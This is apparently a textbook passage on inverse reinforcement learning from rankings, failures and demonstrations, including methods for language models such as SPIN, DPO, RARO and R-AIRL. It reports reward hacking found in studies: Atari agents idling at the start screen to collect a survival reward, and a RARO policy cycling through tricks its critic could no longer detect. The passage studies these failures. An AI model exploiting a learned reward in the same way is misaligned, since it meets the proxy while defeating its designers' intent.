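Bradley and Terry published the σ(r₁ − r₂) model of preferences, mentioned earlier, in 1952. For rankings, r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards R(τ) of whole trajectories. If a judge prefers τ₂ to τ₁, the loss is minus the log of the probability the model gives to that choice, −log σ(R(τ₂) − R(τ₁)) = log(1 + exp(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂))). If a judge prefers A to B 80% of the time, the model gives a reward gap of log 4. The maximum-entropy model gave the same gap for the 80/20 expert because that expert also chooses between two options.

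For a reward w·f(τ), a gradient step of size 1 on one pair adds

σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)) · (f(τ₂) − f(τ₁))

to the weights. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the step was the expert's average features minus the model's. Here the worse trajectory takes the model's place, and it stays fixed. The factor in front is the probability that the model gives to the wrong order. It shrinks as the reward gap grows but never reaches zero, so the weights don't settle when a learner matches the better run.

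If the judgements are consistent, the loss only requires the better run to have the higher total reward. This rules out the zero reward, but scaling up any reward that ranks the runs correctly brings the loss closer to zero. A limit or penalty on the reward therefore has to set its scale, as with Ng and Russell's rule.

### Three walks, first as demonstrations and then as a ranking

Suppose a robot can walk any whole number of metres from 0 to 6, and we have recordings of it walking 1, 2 and 3 metres. Distance is the only feature, so the reward is w times the number of metres.

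If the three walks are equally good demonstrations, the maximum-entropy model has to match their average of 2 metres. A robot that picked a distance at random would average 3 metres, so the weight is negative, about −0.26. The soft-optimal robot averages 2 metres, while a robot that maximises the reward stays where it is.

Now suppose a judge ranks 3 metres above 2, and 2 above 1. With a penalty of ½w², the total loss over the three pairs is

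2 · log(1 + exp(−w)) + log(1 + exp(−2w)) + ½w²,

which is lowest at w ≈ 0.88. A robot that maximises this reward walks all 6 metres, and the soft-optimal robot averages 5.3.

Extrapolating from 3 metres to 6 depends on the class of rewards as well as the ranking. If every distance had a separate reward with the same squared penalty, the reward would be 0.59 for 3 metres, −0.59 for 1 metre, and zero for 2 metres and every unrecorded distance. The best choice would then be 3 metres, which only matches the best recording. Extrapolation assumes that whatever made the better recordings better remains good beyond them. The ranking doesn't show whether this is true, since it would be the same if there were a ditch after 4 metres.

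Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe demonstrations and rankings with a single formula:

P(choice) = exp(β · R(choice)) / Σ exp(β · R(option)),

where the sum is over the available options and β measures how reliably the person picks good ones. A demonstration is a choice from all possible trajectories, and a preference is a choice from two. The formula also applies to someone who switches a robot off, because that person prefers the robot stopping where it is to the rest of its planned trajectory.

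A demonstration doesn't show which options the demonstrator had, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan warn that a wrong guess about them can lead to a worse inferred reward. In the walking example, the person operating the robot may have been unable to get it past 3 metres. If the options are 0 to 3 metres, the same three demonstrations imply a weight of +0.42 instead of −0.26. A ranking avoids this problem because both options are recorded.

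A single comparison rules out fewer reward functions than a demonstration does. In experiments where an algorithm chose which kind of feedback to request, demonstrations were the most informative at first and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

### T-REX: learning from ranked runs

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used the Bradley–Terry loss in Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX). T-REX trains a neural network to assign a reward to each state, using a few ranked trajectories that contain states but no actions. The loss compares the summed rewards of short clips, and each clip inherits the rank of its trajectory. This produces thousands of training pairs from a dozen trajectories, though some labels are wrong because a bad trajectory can contain a good stretch.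 Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the learned reward.

In the main Atari tests, T-REX learned from 12 demonstrations per game by partly trained agents, ranked by their true scores. It beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. On three simulated robots, it beat the best demonstration in seven of eight settings. In the other setting, on the Ant robot, it covered a distance of 7, compared with 55 for the best demonstration.

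The demonstrators were easy to beat, since the best HalfCheetah demonstrations covered between 6% and 45% of the distance that an agent trained on the true reward could cover. The Atari figures also come from the best of three training runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance.

T-REX still worked with moderately inaccurate rankings. Its performance on Hopper held up with about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order. When Brown and colleagues paid online workers to compare videos of the Atari runs, their majority judgements were right for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, but it scored almost nothing on Enduro, where the judgements were least accurate. With recordings of human novices, it beat the best player in three of five games but failed on Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, which both involve mazes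 and several goals.

### D-REX: making a ranking by adding noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for a judge. Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX) clones the demonstrator, then runs the clone at increasing noise levels, where the noise level ε is the probability of replacing each action with a random one. It ranks less noisy runs above noisier ones and trains a reward on these rankings with T-REX's loss. Features that become more common as noise increases get lower rewards, and features that are equally common at every noise level have little effect.

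For each Atari game, D-REX started from ten unranked demonstrations and generated 20 runs at each of five noise levels. The table compares each method with its own demonstrations. The last column shows results for an agent that received a reward of 1 at every step.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
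| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

The best of three D-REX training runs beat the best demonstration in six of seven games and on both robots tested. On Hopper, GAIL scored higher than D-REX, 2,700 to 2,072.

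Brown, Goo and Niekum also give a condition that guarantees an improvement over the demonstrations. Assume that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features and that the absolute values of its weights sum to at most 1. Let J* be the highest possible return and J_D the demonstrations' average return. The learner does better than J_D if

J* − J_D > d + 2e/(1 − γ),

where e is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and d is the largest difference between the optimal policy and the learner in any discounted feature total. With γ = 0.99, an error of just 0.01 per state adds 2 to the right-hand side. The guarantee therefore applies mainly to poor demonstrators, like those in the experiments.

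D-REX also relies on noise making behaviour worse. If the clone picks the best action with probability β and there are many actions, the expected share of bad actions at noise level ε is 1 − β(1 − ε), which rises with ε. But this share doesn't reflect the consequences of those actions. On most Atari games, a clone with no noise often got stuck, for example by never releasing a new ball in Breakout, so the lowest noise level had to be 2%.

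*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) questions whether performance always falls with noise in more complex tasks. It also objects that T-REX and D-REX fix the reward before training the policy, which can then reach states that the demonstrations don't cover. Its method infers the demonstrators' levels of expertise from mixed recordings, without rankings. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) approaches imperfect experts through the set of feasible rewards.

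### Features that only go along with rank

A reward learned from rankings can depend on any feature that rises or falls with rank. Suppose the robot's walks of 1, 2 and 3 metres took 1, 2 and 3 minutes, and time is a second feature. The ranking can't separate the effects of distance and time, so a squared penalty on both weights gives 0.61 per metre and 0.61 per minute. Standing still for ten minutes then gets a reward of 6.1, while the best recorded walk gets only 3.7.

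D-REX had a similar problem. Its learned reward functions often gave a small reward for staying alive, and some agents stayed at the start screen to collect it. Brown, Goo and Niekum fixed this by adding runs in which the player does nothing and ranking them last. This fix requires some knowledge of the games.

The last column of the table shows results for a reward of 1 per step, to test how much survival alone explains. Agents trained with this reward beat the best demonstration in three of the seven games, and beat D-REX on Pong. D-REX did better on the other six, so its rewards contained more than a survival bonus. But staying alive may explain much of its success on Beam Rider and Q*bert.

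The reward T-REX learned for Pong favoured long games with no clear winner. Its designers had hidden the score and remaining lives from the reward network so that its output would not depend on the score instead of the play, but they could only hide features they had thought of.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that irrelevant features, errors in the preferences and missing information about the state can all make the learned reward worse. A policy trained on such a reward tends to move away from the reward's training data and into states where the learned reward is high but the true reward is low. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion and compares it to a failure in the game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right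 and agents can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

### Learning from failures

A recording marked as a failure also carries a quality label. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, point out that failures are often available anyway, for example when a person learns by trial and error, and can be easier to produce than successes. Their method extends maximum causal entropy, which matches the features of the successes. As *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains, it adds a term to the objective that favours features unlike those of the failures:

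Σ w_k z_k − (λ/2) Σ w_k²,

where z_k is the difference between the learner's and the failures' average for feature k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on the weights.

For a given learner, the best weight is z_k/λ. If 90% of failed drives cross the grass, 10% of the learner's drives do, and λ = 1, crossing the grass gets a weight of −0.8. If every drive, failed or learned, begins by leaving the garage, the two rates are equal and that feature gets a weight of zero. The method therefore doesn't penalise a feature merely because it occurs in failures. In tests with simulated and real robots, it learned faster and generalised better than maximum causal entropy alone, especially when successes were scarce.

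*Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a neural-network version that reduces the learning rate for failures as training proceeds. In *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, Wu and Cao (2025) trained a discriminator to reward an agent for behaving unlike recorded failures, in tasks whose own rewards are rare. They report results competitive with existing methods. *Learning from Failures* uses "failures" to mean pairs of language-model outputs that a reward model ranks wrongly or by too small a margin, and its method puts stricter constraints on those pairs.

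### When the comparison contains successes

Treating all comparison data as failures is a problem when some of the runs succeeded. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that GAIL has this problem. As the learner improves, more of its samples are successes, but the discriminator is still trained to distinguish them from the expert's. It may then rely on irrelevant details, such as the lighting, and give good behaviour a low reward.

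Their remedy is to treat the learner's samples as an unlabelled mixture, with a share η of successes and 1 − η of failures. If the expert's samples are typical successes, the average loss on failures follows by subtraction:

(1 − η) · E_fail[−log(1 − D)] = E_π[−log(1 − D)] − η · E_E[−log(1 − D)].

The discriminator minimises this plus η · E_E[−log D], so it learns to separate success from failure without labelled failures. Its optimal output is D = η · ρ_E/ρ_π, as long as that value doesn't exceed 1.

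If the expert always succeeds and the learner succeeds half the time, GAIL's ideal discriminator scores success at 0.67. This score falls to 0.5 once the learner always succeeds. With the correct η, the new discriminator scores success at 1 in both cases.

With limited data, a flexible network can make the right-hand side of the equation very negative by scoring the recorded expert samples near 1 and everything else near 0. The right-hand side estimates an average loss on failures, which can't be negative, so Xu and Denil stop it from falling more than slightly below zero. In effect, a fraction of about η of the learner's samples must score as well as the expert's, and which samples those are depends on the network.

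The experiments used a simulated walking robot and an arm that lifted or stacked objects, with camera images as input to the discriminator. All versions did well on walking. On lifting, GAIL learned nothing without heavy image augmentation, while the new method came close to the expert. On stacking, the new method fell short of the expert but did much better than augmented GAIL. On lifting, GAIL's discriminator also gave lower and lower scores to expert recordings it hadn't trained on, which supports the explanation that it was memorising details.

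The method's performance depends on η. On the lifting task, a low value made the discriminator classify everything as failure, a high value made it classify everything as success, and ½ worked best. The share of successes that η represents should rise during training, but Xu and Denil kept η fixed and chose it by trial. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) uses the same loss on stored recordings, also with η = ½.

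Xu and Denil also used their classifier to limit errors in rewards learned from labelled states. The classifier estimates where the reward model is reliable, and the agent receives the learned reward only there. On the lifting task, an unfiltered reward model kept giving high rewards after the arm had dropped the object while its gripper was out of the camera's view. With the filter, the reward stopped as soon as the gripper left the view.

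The labelled states in that test came from every stage of training, up to a fully trained expert, so the reward model didn't need to extrapolate to better behaviour. With T-REX's poor demonstrations, the same filter might remove the reward from new states better than any in the demonstrations.

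## Language models: which outputs the demonstrations are compared with

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, describe this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token. If the text is "The colour of the sky is" and the model chooses "blue", the next state is always "The colour of the sky is blue". Transitions are therefore deterministic and known in advance, and the learner needs only computing time to practise. It lacks a reward, however, because the users' intentions aren't written down anywhere.

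The demonstrations are responses to prompts, written by people or by a stronger model. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict each token of these responses from the text before it, which is behavioural cloning. Write x for the prompt and y for the response. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so

KL(p_E(y|x)‖π(y|x)) = constant − E_E[Σ_t log π(y_t|x, y_<t)],

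where p_E is the demonstrator's distribution over responses and y_<t is the text before token t. Fine-tuning therefore minimises the forward KL from the demonstrations to the model. For a car, the forward KL between occupancies is a different objective from cloning, because many routes lead to the same position. A text state contains its whole history, so only one sequence of choices leads to it, and for complete responses the two objectives coincide.

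The mode-seeking reverse KL is harder to minimise because it depends on p_E(y|x), which is unknown. A discriminator can estimate the ratio of p_E to the model's distribution, as in adversarial imitation, but Sun and van der Schaar consider repeated adversarial training too unstable and compute-intensive for language models. They train a classifier D once, on two fixed sets of text, and use log D − log(1 − D) as the reward, so the choice of sets determines what the reward measures.

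### Who wrote a text, and how good it is

The text can come from the base model, the fine-tuned model, or the demonstrator. An ideal classifier trained to distinguish two of these sources gives each response y to a prompt x the score log(p₁(y|x)/p₂(y|x)), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of that response under the two sources. The score reflects every difference between the sources, including those unrelated to quality.

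For example, suppose that 90% of the demonstrator's responses are helpful, compared with 30% of the base model's and 60% of the fine-tuned model's. The demonstrator also has a habit of style that appears in 99% of its responses. It appears in 1% of the base model's and, because the small model can hardly reproduce it, in only 2% of the fine-tuned model's. If helpfulness and style are independent, the classifier adds these amounts to a response's score:

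| Text scored higher | Text scored lower | For being helpful | For the habit of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Base model's | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| Demonstrations | Fine-tuned model's | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| Fine-tuned model's | Base model's | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The first two rewards score an unhelpful response with the right style above a helpful one without it. The second pairing is worse than the first because fine-tuning has narrowed the gap in helpfulness but barely changed the gap in style. Sun and van der Schaar make the same argument in general terms and recommend the third pairing, whose two sources are versions of one model and so differ in fewer irrelevant ways. Human preference data usually avoid the problem in a similar way, because one model writes both responses in each pair.

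The third pairing removes only the differences that the learner can't copy. If the fine-tuned model reproduced the habit half the time, the habit would add 4.6 to the score and again outweigh helpfulness.

This reward can also let the learner outperform the fine-tuned model, much as D-REX's rankings let its learner outperform the demonstrations. If the fine-tuned model is the reference and the KL penalty has weight 1, training on the ideal third reward raises the share of helpful responses from 60% to 84%. But the method treats every change from fine-tuning as an improvement, so it would also amplify any change for the worse.

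### Testing the three pairings

Sun and van der Schaar used prompts from the Harmless and Helpful parts of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations. GPT-4's content filter blocked many of the Harmless prompts, so there were only about 25,600 Harmless demonstrations, compared with 42,700 Helpful ones. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the Harmless task and the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma on the Helpful task.

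Sun and van der Schaar first scored responses with publicly available reward models. On these scores, fine-tuning alone raised GPT-2 above GPT-4 on Harmless, although GPT-4's refusals and filtered answers may have lowered its score there. Gemma remained below GPT-4 on Helpful. Sun and van der Schaar attribute the difference to the wider range of good responses on Helpful, since forward-KL training pushes a model to cover all of them at once.

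They then tested the rewards with best-of-N sampling, in which the fine-tuned model generates N responses to a prompt and the one with the highest reward is kept. This requires no further training, so differences in the results come from the reward. The third pairing scored best of the three and matched or beat a reward trained on human preferences.

GPT-4 judged a second comparison, which included only the third pairing:

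| Comparison | Harmless: win, tie, loss | Helpful: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|
| Third pairing against the fine-tuned model | 67.7%, 14.7%, 17.6% | 93.2%, 3.9%, 2.9% |
| Preference reward against the fine-tuned model | 48.6%, 26.0%, 25.4% | 94.3%, 3.6%, 2.1% |
| Third pairing against the preference reward | 42.2%, 35.1%, 22.7% | 31.8%, 29.8%, 38.3% |

The large wins over the fine-tuned model show that the reward can pick good responses from many candidates, but the preference reward did this equally well on Helpful. In the last row, which is more informative, a reward learned without human comparisons did better than the preference reward on Harmless and slightly worse on Helpful.

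GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, so any bias toward its own style would favour the reward learned from those demonstrations. The evidence that the third pairing beats the other two comes entirely from the public reward models, which are also imperfect measures of quality. Both learners were far weaker than GPT-4. A stronger learner could copy more of the demonstrator's habits, and the third pairing would then filter out fewer of them.

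### The reward inside a language model

As shown earlier, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β is the reference model reweighted by exp(r(x,y)/β). If Z(x) is the total that the reweighted probabilities are divided by, solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The loss, as Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) give it in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, becomes

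−log σ(β log(π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)) − β log(π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x))),

where y₊ is the preferred response and y₋ the other one. Only the language model appears in it, so there is no separate reward model to train.

Any language model is therefore the best policy when the reward is its own log-ratio to the reference. The ideal reward from the third pairing is such a log-ratio, that of the fine-tuned model to the base model. Anyone with access to both models could calculate it directly, although a trained classifier may generalise differently.

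### The model's previous version as comparison

DPO needs a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt, but demonstrations supply only the preferred one. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN; Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's own answer to the same prompt as the rejected response. The model that generated these answers also serves as the reference model. After each round of training, the new version takes over both roles.

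In the two-action problem, suppose the previous version chooses A half the time. In 40% of pairs, the demonstration is A and the model's answer is B, and in 10% it is the other way round. In the remaining pairs, the two answers are the same, so they have no effect. With β = 1, the loss is lowest when the odds of A rise by a factor of 0.4/0.1 = 4, which raises the model's probability of choosing A from 50% to 80% in one round. In the next round, each kind of mismatch makes up 16% of pairs, so their effects cancel and the model stays at 80%. Like GAIL's reward, SPIN's training signal vanishes once the learner matches the demonstrations.

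A smaller β makes the model overshoot. With β = ½, the first round multiplies the odds by 16, so the model chooses A 94% of the time. The next round takes it back to 50%, and it keeps alternating between 94% and 50% if each round runs to completion.

The signal can also fade before the model matches the demonstrations. Each pair's gradient carries the factor σ(−m), where m is β times the difference between the two log-ratios. This difference adds up quickly over long responses. Suppose both responses have 200 tokens, and training raises the log-probability of each demonstrated token by 0.02 and lowers that of each rejected token by the same amount. With β = 1, m is then 8 and the factor is about 0.0003, so the pair has almost no further effect. A new round starts from m = 0 with fresh answers.

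Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, arrive at a similar method from inverse reinforcement learning. They look for the reward whose best policy, under a KL penalty, makes the demonstrations most likely. With DPO's implicit reward, the gradient is

E_E[∇ log π(y|x)] − E_π[∇ log π(y′|x)],

where y′ is the model's own response. They emphasise that this contrasts demonstrations with generated text even though the data contain only demonstrations. However, when the gradient is taken directly with respect to the language model's weights, the second term averages to zero, because Σ π(y′|x) · ∇ log π(y′|x) = ∇ Σ π(y′|x) and the probabilities always sum to one. With fresh samples, the formula therefore gives the same average gradient as ordinary fine-tuning. The practical algorithm differs from fine-tuning because it applies a log-sigmoid to each pair and keeps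 using the same generated responses while the model changes.

Li and colleagues also give an example with three possible responses, a uniform reference and a single demonstration. Fine-tuning moves all the probability to the demonstrated response. If the reward must lie between 0 and R, the reward-based method gives that response a probability of only exp(R/β)/(2 + exp(R/β)), which is 79% when R/β = 2. The other responses remain possible only because the reward is limited. Without the limit, R could keep growing, and the result would approach that of fine-tuning.

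Their algorithm includes SPIN as a special case and allows the model to generate new responses more often. On Zephyr, a fine-tuned model with seven billion parameters, two rounds of SPIN raised the average score over six standard benchmarks from 59.48% to 61.02%. Generating more often made little difference, with scores between 59.85% and 61.03% depending on the settings. On the smaller Pythia 1.4B, fine-tuning scored 37.27%, SPIN at most 37.35%, and the best version with more frequent generation 37.69%.

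Li and colleagues also tested whether the learned models could distinguish good responses from bad ones. They trained only on the preferred responses from HH-RLHF. On held-out pairs, fine-tuning gave the rejected response a higher probability on average, while both of their reward-based methods favoured the preferred one.

### A separate reward model

In their 2025 follow-up, Zeng and colleagues train a reward network separate from the policy. In each round, they first train this network with the Bradley–Terry loss to score demonstrations above the current policy's responses. They then use reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to improve the policy on that reward.

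The first experiment trained a Pythia model with one billion parameters to summarise online posts, using 10,000 demonstration summaries generated by a Pythia model with 6.9 billion. With GPT-4o as judge, the smaller model's win rate against the larger one was 24% after fine-tuning and then rose to 33%. The reward network also became more accurate on human preferences that it hadn't been trained on. However, the larger model had been trained on human preferences, so its summaries contained some of that information.

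A second experiment used Mistral 7B and the UltraChat dialogue dataset. It compared the method with SPIN over two rounds:

| Model | Benchmark average | Conversation score, out of 10 | Accuracy as a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 60.0% | 5.37 | 55.9% |
| SPIN, second round | 59.8% | 3.29 | 38.9% |
| Separate reward, second round | 62.8% | 6.60 | 69.8% |

SPIN had scored 6.16 on the conversation test after its first round, so the second round lowered its score. Overshooting like that in the two-action example could cause such a drop, but the results don't show the cause.

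The separate reward network compares demonstrations directly with the learner's text, so it can learn to recognise who wrote a text instead of judging how good it is. Training it to score UltraChat's text above the learner's raised its accuracy from 37% to 80% on ordinary chat and from 74% to 88% on reasoning. But its accuracy on safety questions fell from 62% to 49%, about what random guessing would give.

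### Likelihood plus a temporal-difference penalty

Using generated text as comparison data requires generating it, which is slow. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by adapting offline IQ-Learn, which uses expert data alone. Starting from the χ² divergence, they minimise

E_E[−log π(a|s) + λ · (V(s) + log π(a|s) − γV(s′))²].

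As before, this is cloning plus a penalty on the implied reward. The squared term is a temporal-difference penalty, which links the values of successive states. It is smallest when each demonstrated token's log-probability equals the change in value to the next state, γV(s′) − V(s). The scores from which the network calculates token probabilities also determine V, so the method needs no second network.

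Increasing the weight λ moves the method gradually away from fine-tuning. In the two-action problem, the learner chooses A 80% of the time with λ = 0, 76% with λ = 0.1 and 68% with λ = ½, so a larger weight keeps more variety in the output. But, like IQ-Learn's original penalty, the weighted penalty averages only over expert data, so it doesn't protect responses missing from the data.

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on T5 models with 250 million to three billion parameters and on a small PaLM 2 model. The tasks included summarisation, translation and school mathematics problems. The method performed slightly better than fine-tuning on the tasks and produced clearly more varied outputs. On small subsets of a summarisation dataset, fine-tuning overfitted and got worse as training continued, whereas the penalised version didn't. Adding an entropy bonus to fine-tuning didn't have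 the same effect.

Adding the model's own samples to the training data barely improved accuracy on the mathematics problems, though it made the output more varied. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that such samples help less here than in robotics because a model that can only append tokens can't undo a mistake. For the smallest T5 model, one update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for fine-tuning and 451 for GAIL. Generating a batch of text took another 443 milliseconds. GAIL also had to start from a fine-tuned model and was very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2.

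The samples were more useful for the reward. When training included a small share of them, the implied reward of a response had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard measure of summary quality and 0.43 with one of translation quality. On mathematics, its correlation with correctness was only 0.17. Rewards calculated in the same way from a model trained by likelihood alone had correlations close to zero throughout.

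### A critic that compares two answers

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Demonstrations often contain only the answer, and calculating that answer's probability would mean summing over every line of reasoning that could lead to it. Reinforcement learning avoids that sum because it only needs a score for each answer the model produces. A program can often check the answer to a mathematics problem, but no comparable check exists for an essay or a poem.

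Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, train a critic to provide the score. In their method, RARO, one language model acts as both policy and critic. As the policy, it reasons about a question and answers it. As the critic, it sees that answer and the expert's, unlabelled, and reasons about which one the expert wrote. The critic gets a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, and the policy gets 1 when the critic picks the policy's answer.

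A critic that judged answers singly would have to guess once the policy matched the expert, and the policy would receive random rewards. RARO's critic instead compares two answers and can call a tie. In one of the settings tested, the critic receives a reward of 0.55 for a tie, so picking one answer as the expert's has a higher expected reward only if the critic is more than 55% likely to be right. When the two answers are equally good, a tie is always the best choice, and the policy then gets the same reward for every answer. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), reinforces answers that score above the average for the same question, so equal scores produce no update, whereas random rewards would produce noisy ones.

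Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath contains general mathematics problems, and in the poetry task GPT-5 judged the models' poems against the expert's. The "other method" in the table is the best of the remaining methods that don't use a checker:

| Task and model size | Fine-tuning | Best other method | RARO | Training with an answer checker |
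|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.0% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry win rate, 7B | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | – |

RARO nearly matched the answer checker on Countdown, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The gap was wider on DeepMath, where judging an answer can be as hard as solving the problem. Another method, which closely resembles SPIN, used three rounds of DPO with the expert's answer preferred to the model's own. On DeepMath with the 7B model, it scored 36.9%, below the 44.2% the model scored before any training. RARO and DPO both used demonstrations and the model's own answers, so the difference lies in how they turned the comparison into a training signal.

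With the 1.5B model on DeepMath, RARO reached 41.3% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 35.9% without the critic's reasoning, to 36.9% when the critic judged answers one at a time, and to 38.6% without the tie option. The last of these drops is small given a standard error of about two points on each figure. The largest drop, to 35.4%, came from removing the store of old answers on which the critic continues to train. The policy then cycled through a fixed set of tricks that the critic could no longer detect.

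The critic can also choose between answers after training. In a knockout tournament among 16 answers, it raised the 1.5B model's accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3% to 53.6%. RARO needed more training steps on Countdown than training with the answer checker did, and its rewards oscillated on poetry. The critic's preferences also changed a lot during training, and Cai and colleagues could not extract a stable set of criteria from its explanations.

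### Sorting the comparison data by the answer

When the demonstrations include reasoning, a discriminator has much more text in which to find signs of who wrote it. This is a problem for adversarial distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's text through a discriminator. According to *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025), Ye and colleagues (2025) and Lee and colleagues (2025) use versions of this method that add the discriminator's score for a whole response to a reward from an external answer checker. The student can't earn the checker's part of the reward by copying the teacher's style.

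In Fanconi and colleagues' own method, R-AIRL, the discriminator's positive examples are the expert's reasoning and any of the learner's attempts that reach the expert's final answer. Its negative examples are attempts that reach a different answer, plus copies of the expert's reasoning with errors inserted. Both sets therefore contain text by both writers, so the discriminator can no longer separate them by authorship alone. To account for the learner's successes, Xu and Denil estimated what share of its samples were successful, whereas R-AIRL identifies each successful sample. The altered copies also give the discriminator negative examples to learn from once the learner answers every question correctly.

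The discriminator scores individual tokens using AIRL's read-out. Fanconi and colleagues trained it on only the last token, every fifteenth token, or all tokens. They tested three models with four to eight billion parameters on school mathematics (GSM8K), medical reasoning and a broad set of science questions. With the best choice of tokens for each case, R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations of model and task.

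The largest reported gain was for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, where last-token scoring raised accuracy from 70.1% to 85.8%, while scoring every token gave 38.4%. Last-token scoring was the best R-AIRL version in most cases. One reason may be that the training step averages the token scores into a single number for the whole response, so it can't use the individual scores to correct particular steps. On the science questions, Llama 3.1 8B reached 43.3% with last-token scoring, compared with 47.2% after fine-tuning.

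Using the learned reward to choose among 16 attempts also improved accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points, and its token scores located the faulty reasoning step with up to 86.1% accuracy.

Fanconi and colleagues say R-AIRL works without an external verifier, because the label comes from agreement with the demonstration. When a question has a single correct answer and the expert gives it, checking for agreement also checks the answer. Fine-tuning doesn't check the learner's attempts this way, so its lower scores don't show how much the learned reward adds beyond rewarding matching answers. Sorting attempts by agreement also can't detect faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer, and it has no obvious equivalent for poems, where two good responses needn't agree on anything.

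## Which reward is recovered, and whether it transfers

In most of the experiments so far, the learner worked in the same environment as the expert, where even a reward for copying the expert's actions is good enough. More than one reward can fit the expert's behaviour, and in a new environment it matters which one a method returns.

### What the expert's behaviour leaves open

Suppose we know the expert's policy π exactly, and know that it is soft-optimal at temperature β. Then β log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q and V are the soft Q-function and value. Writing out Q and rearranging gives

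r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)].

The policy determines the first term, but Cao and colleagues prove that it doesn't restrict V. For any function V of the state, the formula gives exactly one reward that has V as its soft value and π as its soft-optimal policy.

To check this, put the reward into the equation that defines the soft value. For each action, r(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)] becomes β log π(a|s) + V(s). The soft value is then

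β log Σ_a exp((β log π(a|s) + V(s))/β) = V(s),

because the action probabilities sum to one. The equation has no other solution, since each round of soft value iteration shrinks the gap between any two candidate value functions by at least a factor of γ. The soft-optimal policy for this reward is exp((Q − V)/β), which is π again.

Counting parameters gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown values, but the policy supplies only k − 1 independent probabilities per state, or n(k − 1) in total, which leaves n values free.

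Any two rewards in this set differ by Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)] for some function Φ of the state. This is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving an equivalent result in 2002 for models of people's choices.

The 1999 paper shows that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every environment, provided Φ is calculated from the state that actually comes next. A reward r(s,a) instead contains Φ averaged over next states in the old environment. That average is wrong once the transitions change, so the ambiguity can change which policy is optimal.

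Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the result also holds for other policy penalties, provided their slope becomes infinite as an action's probability approaches zero. The Tsallis penalty with q = 2 doesn't meet this condition, so it can leave even more rewards consistent with the expert's behaviour. As shown earlier, if the expert never takes an action, any sufficiently low reward for that action fits.

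### Two lanes and crossed steering

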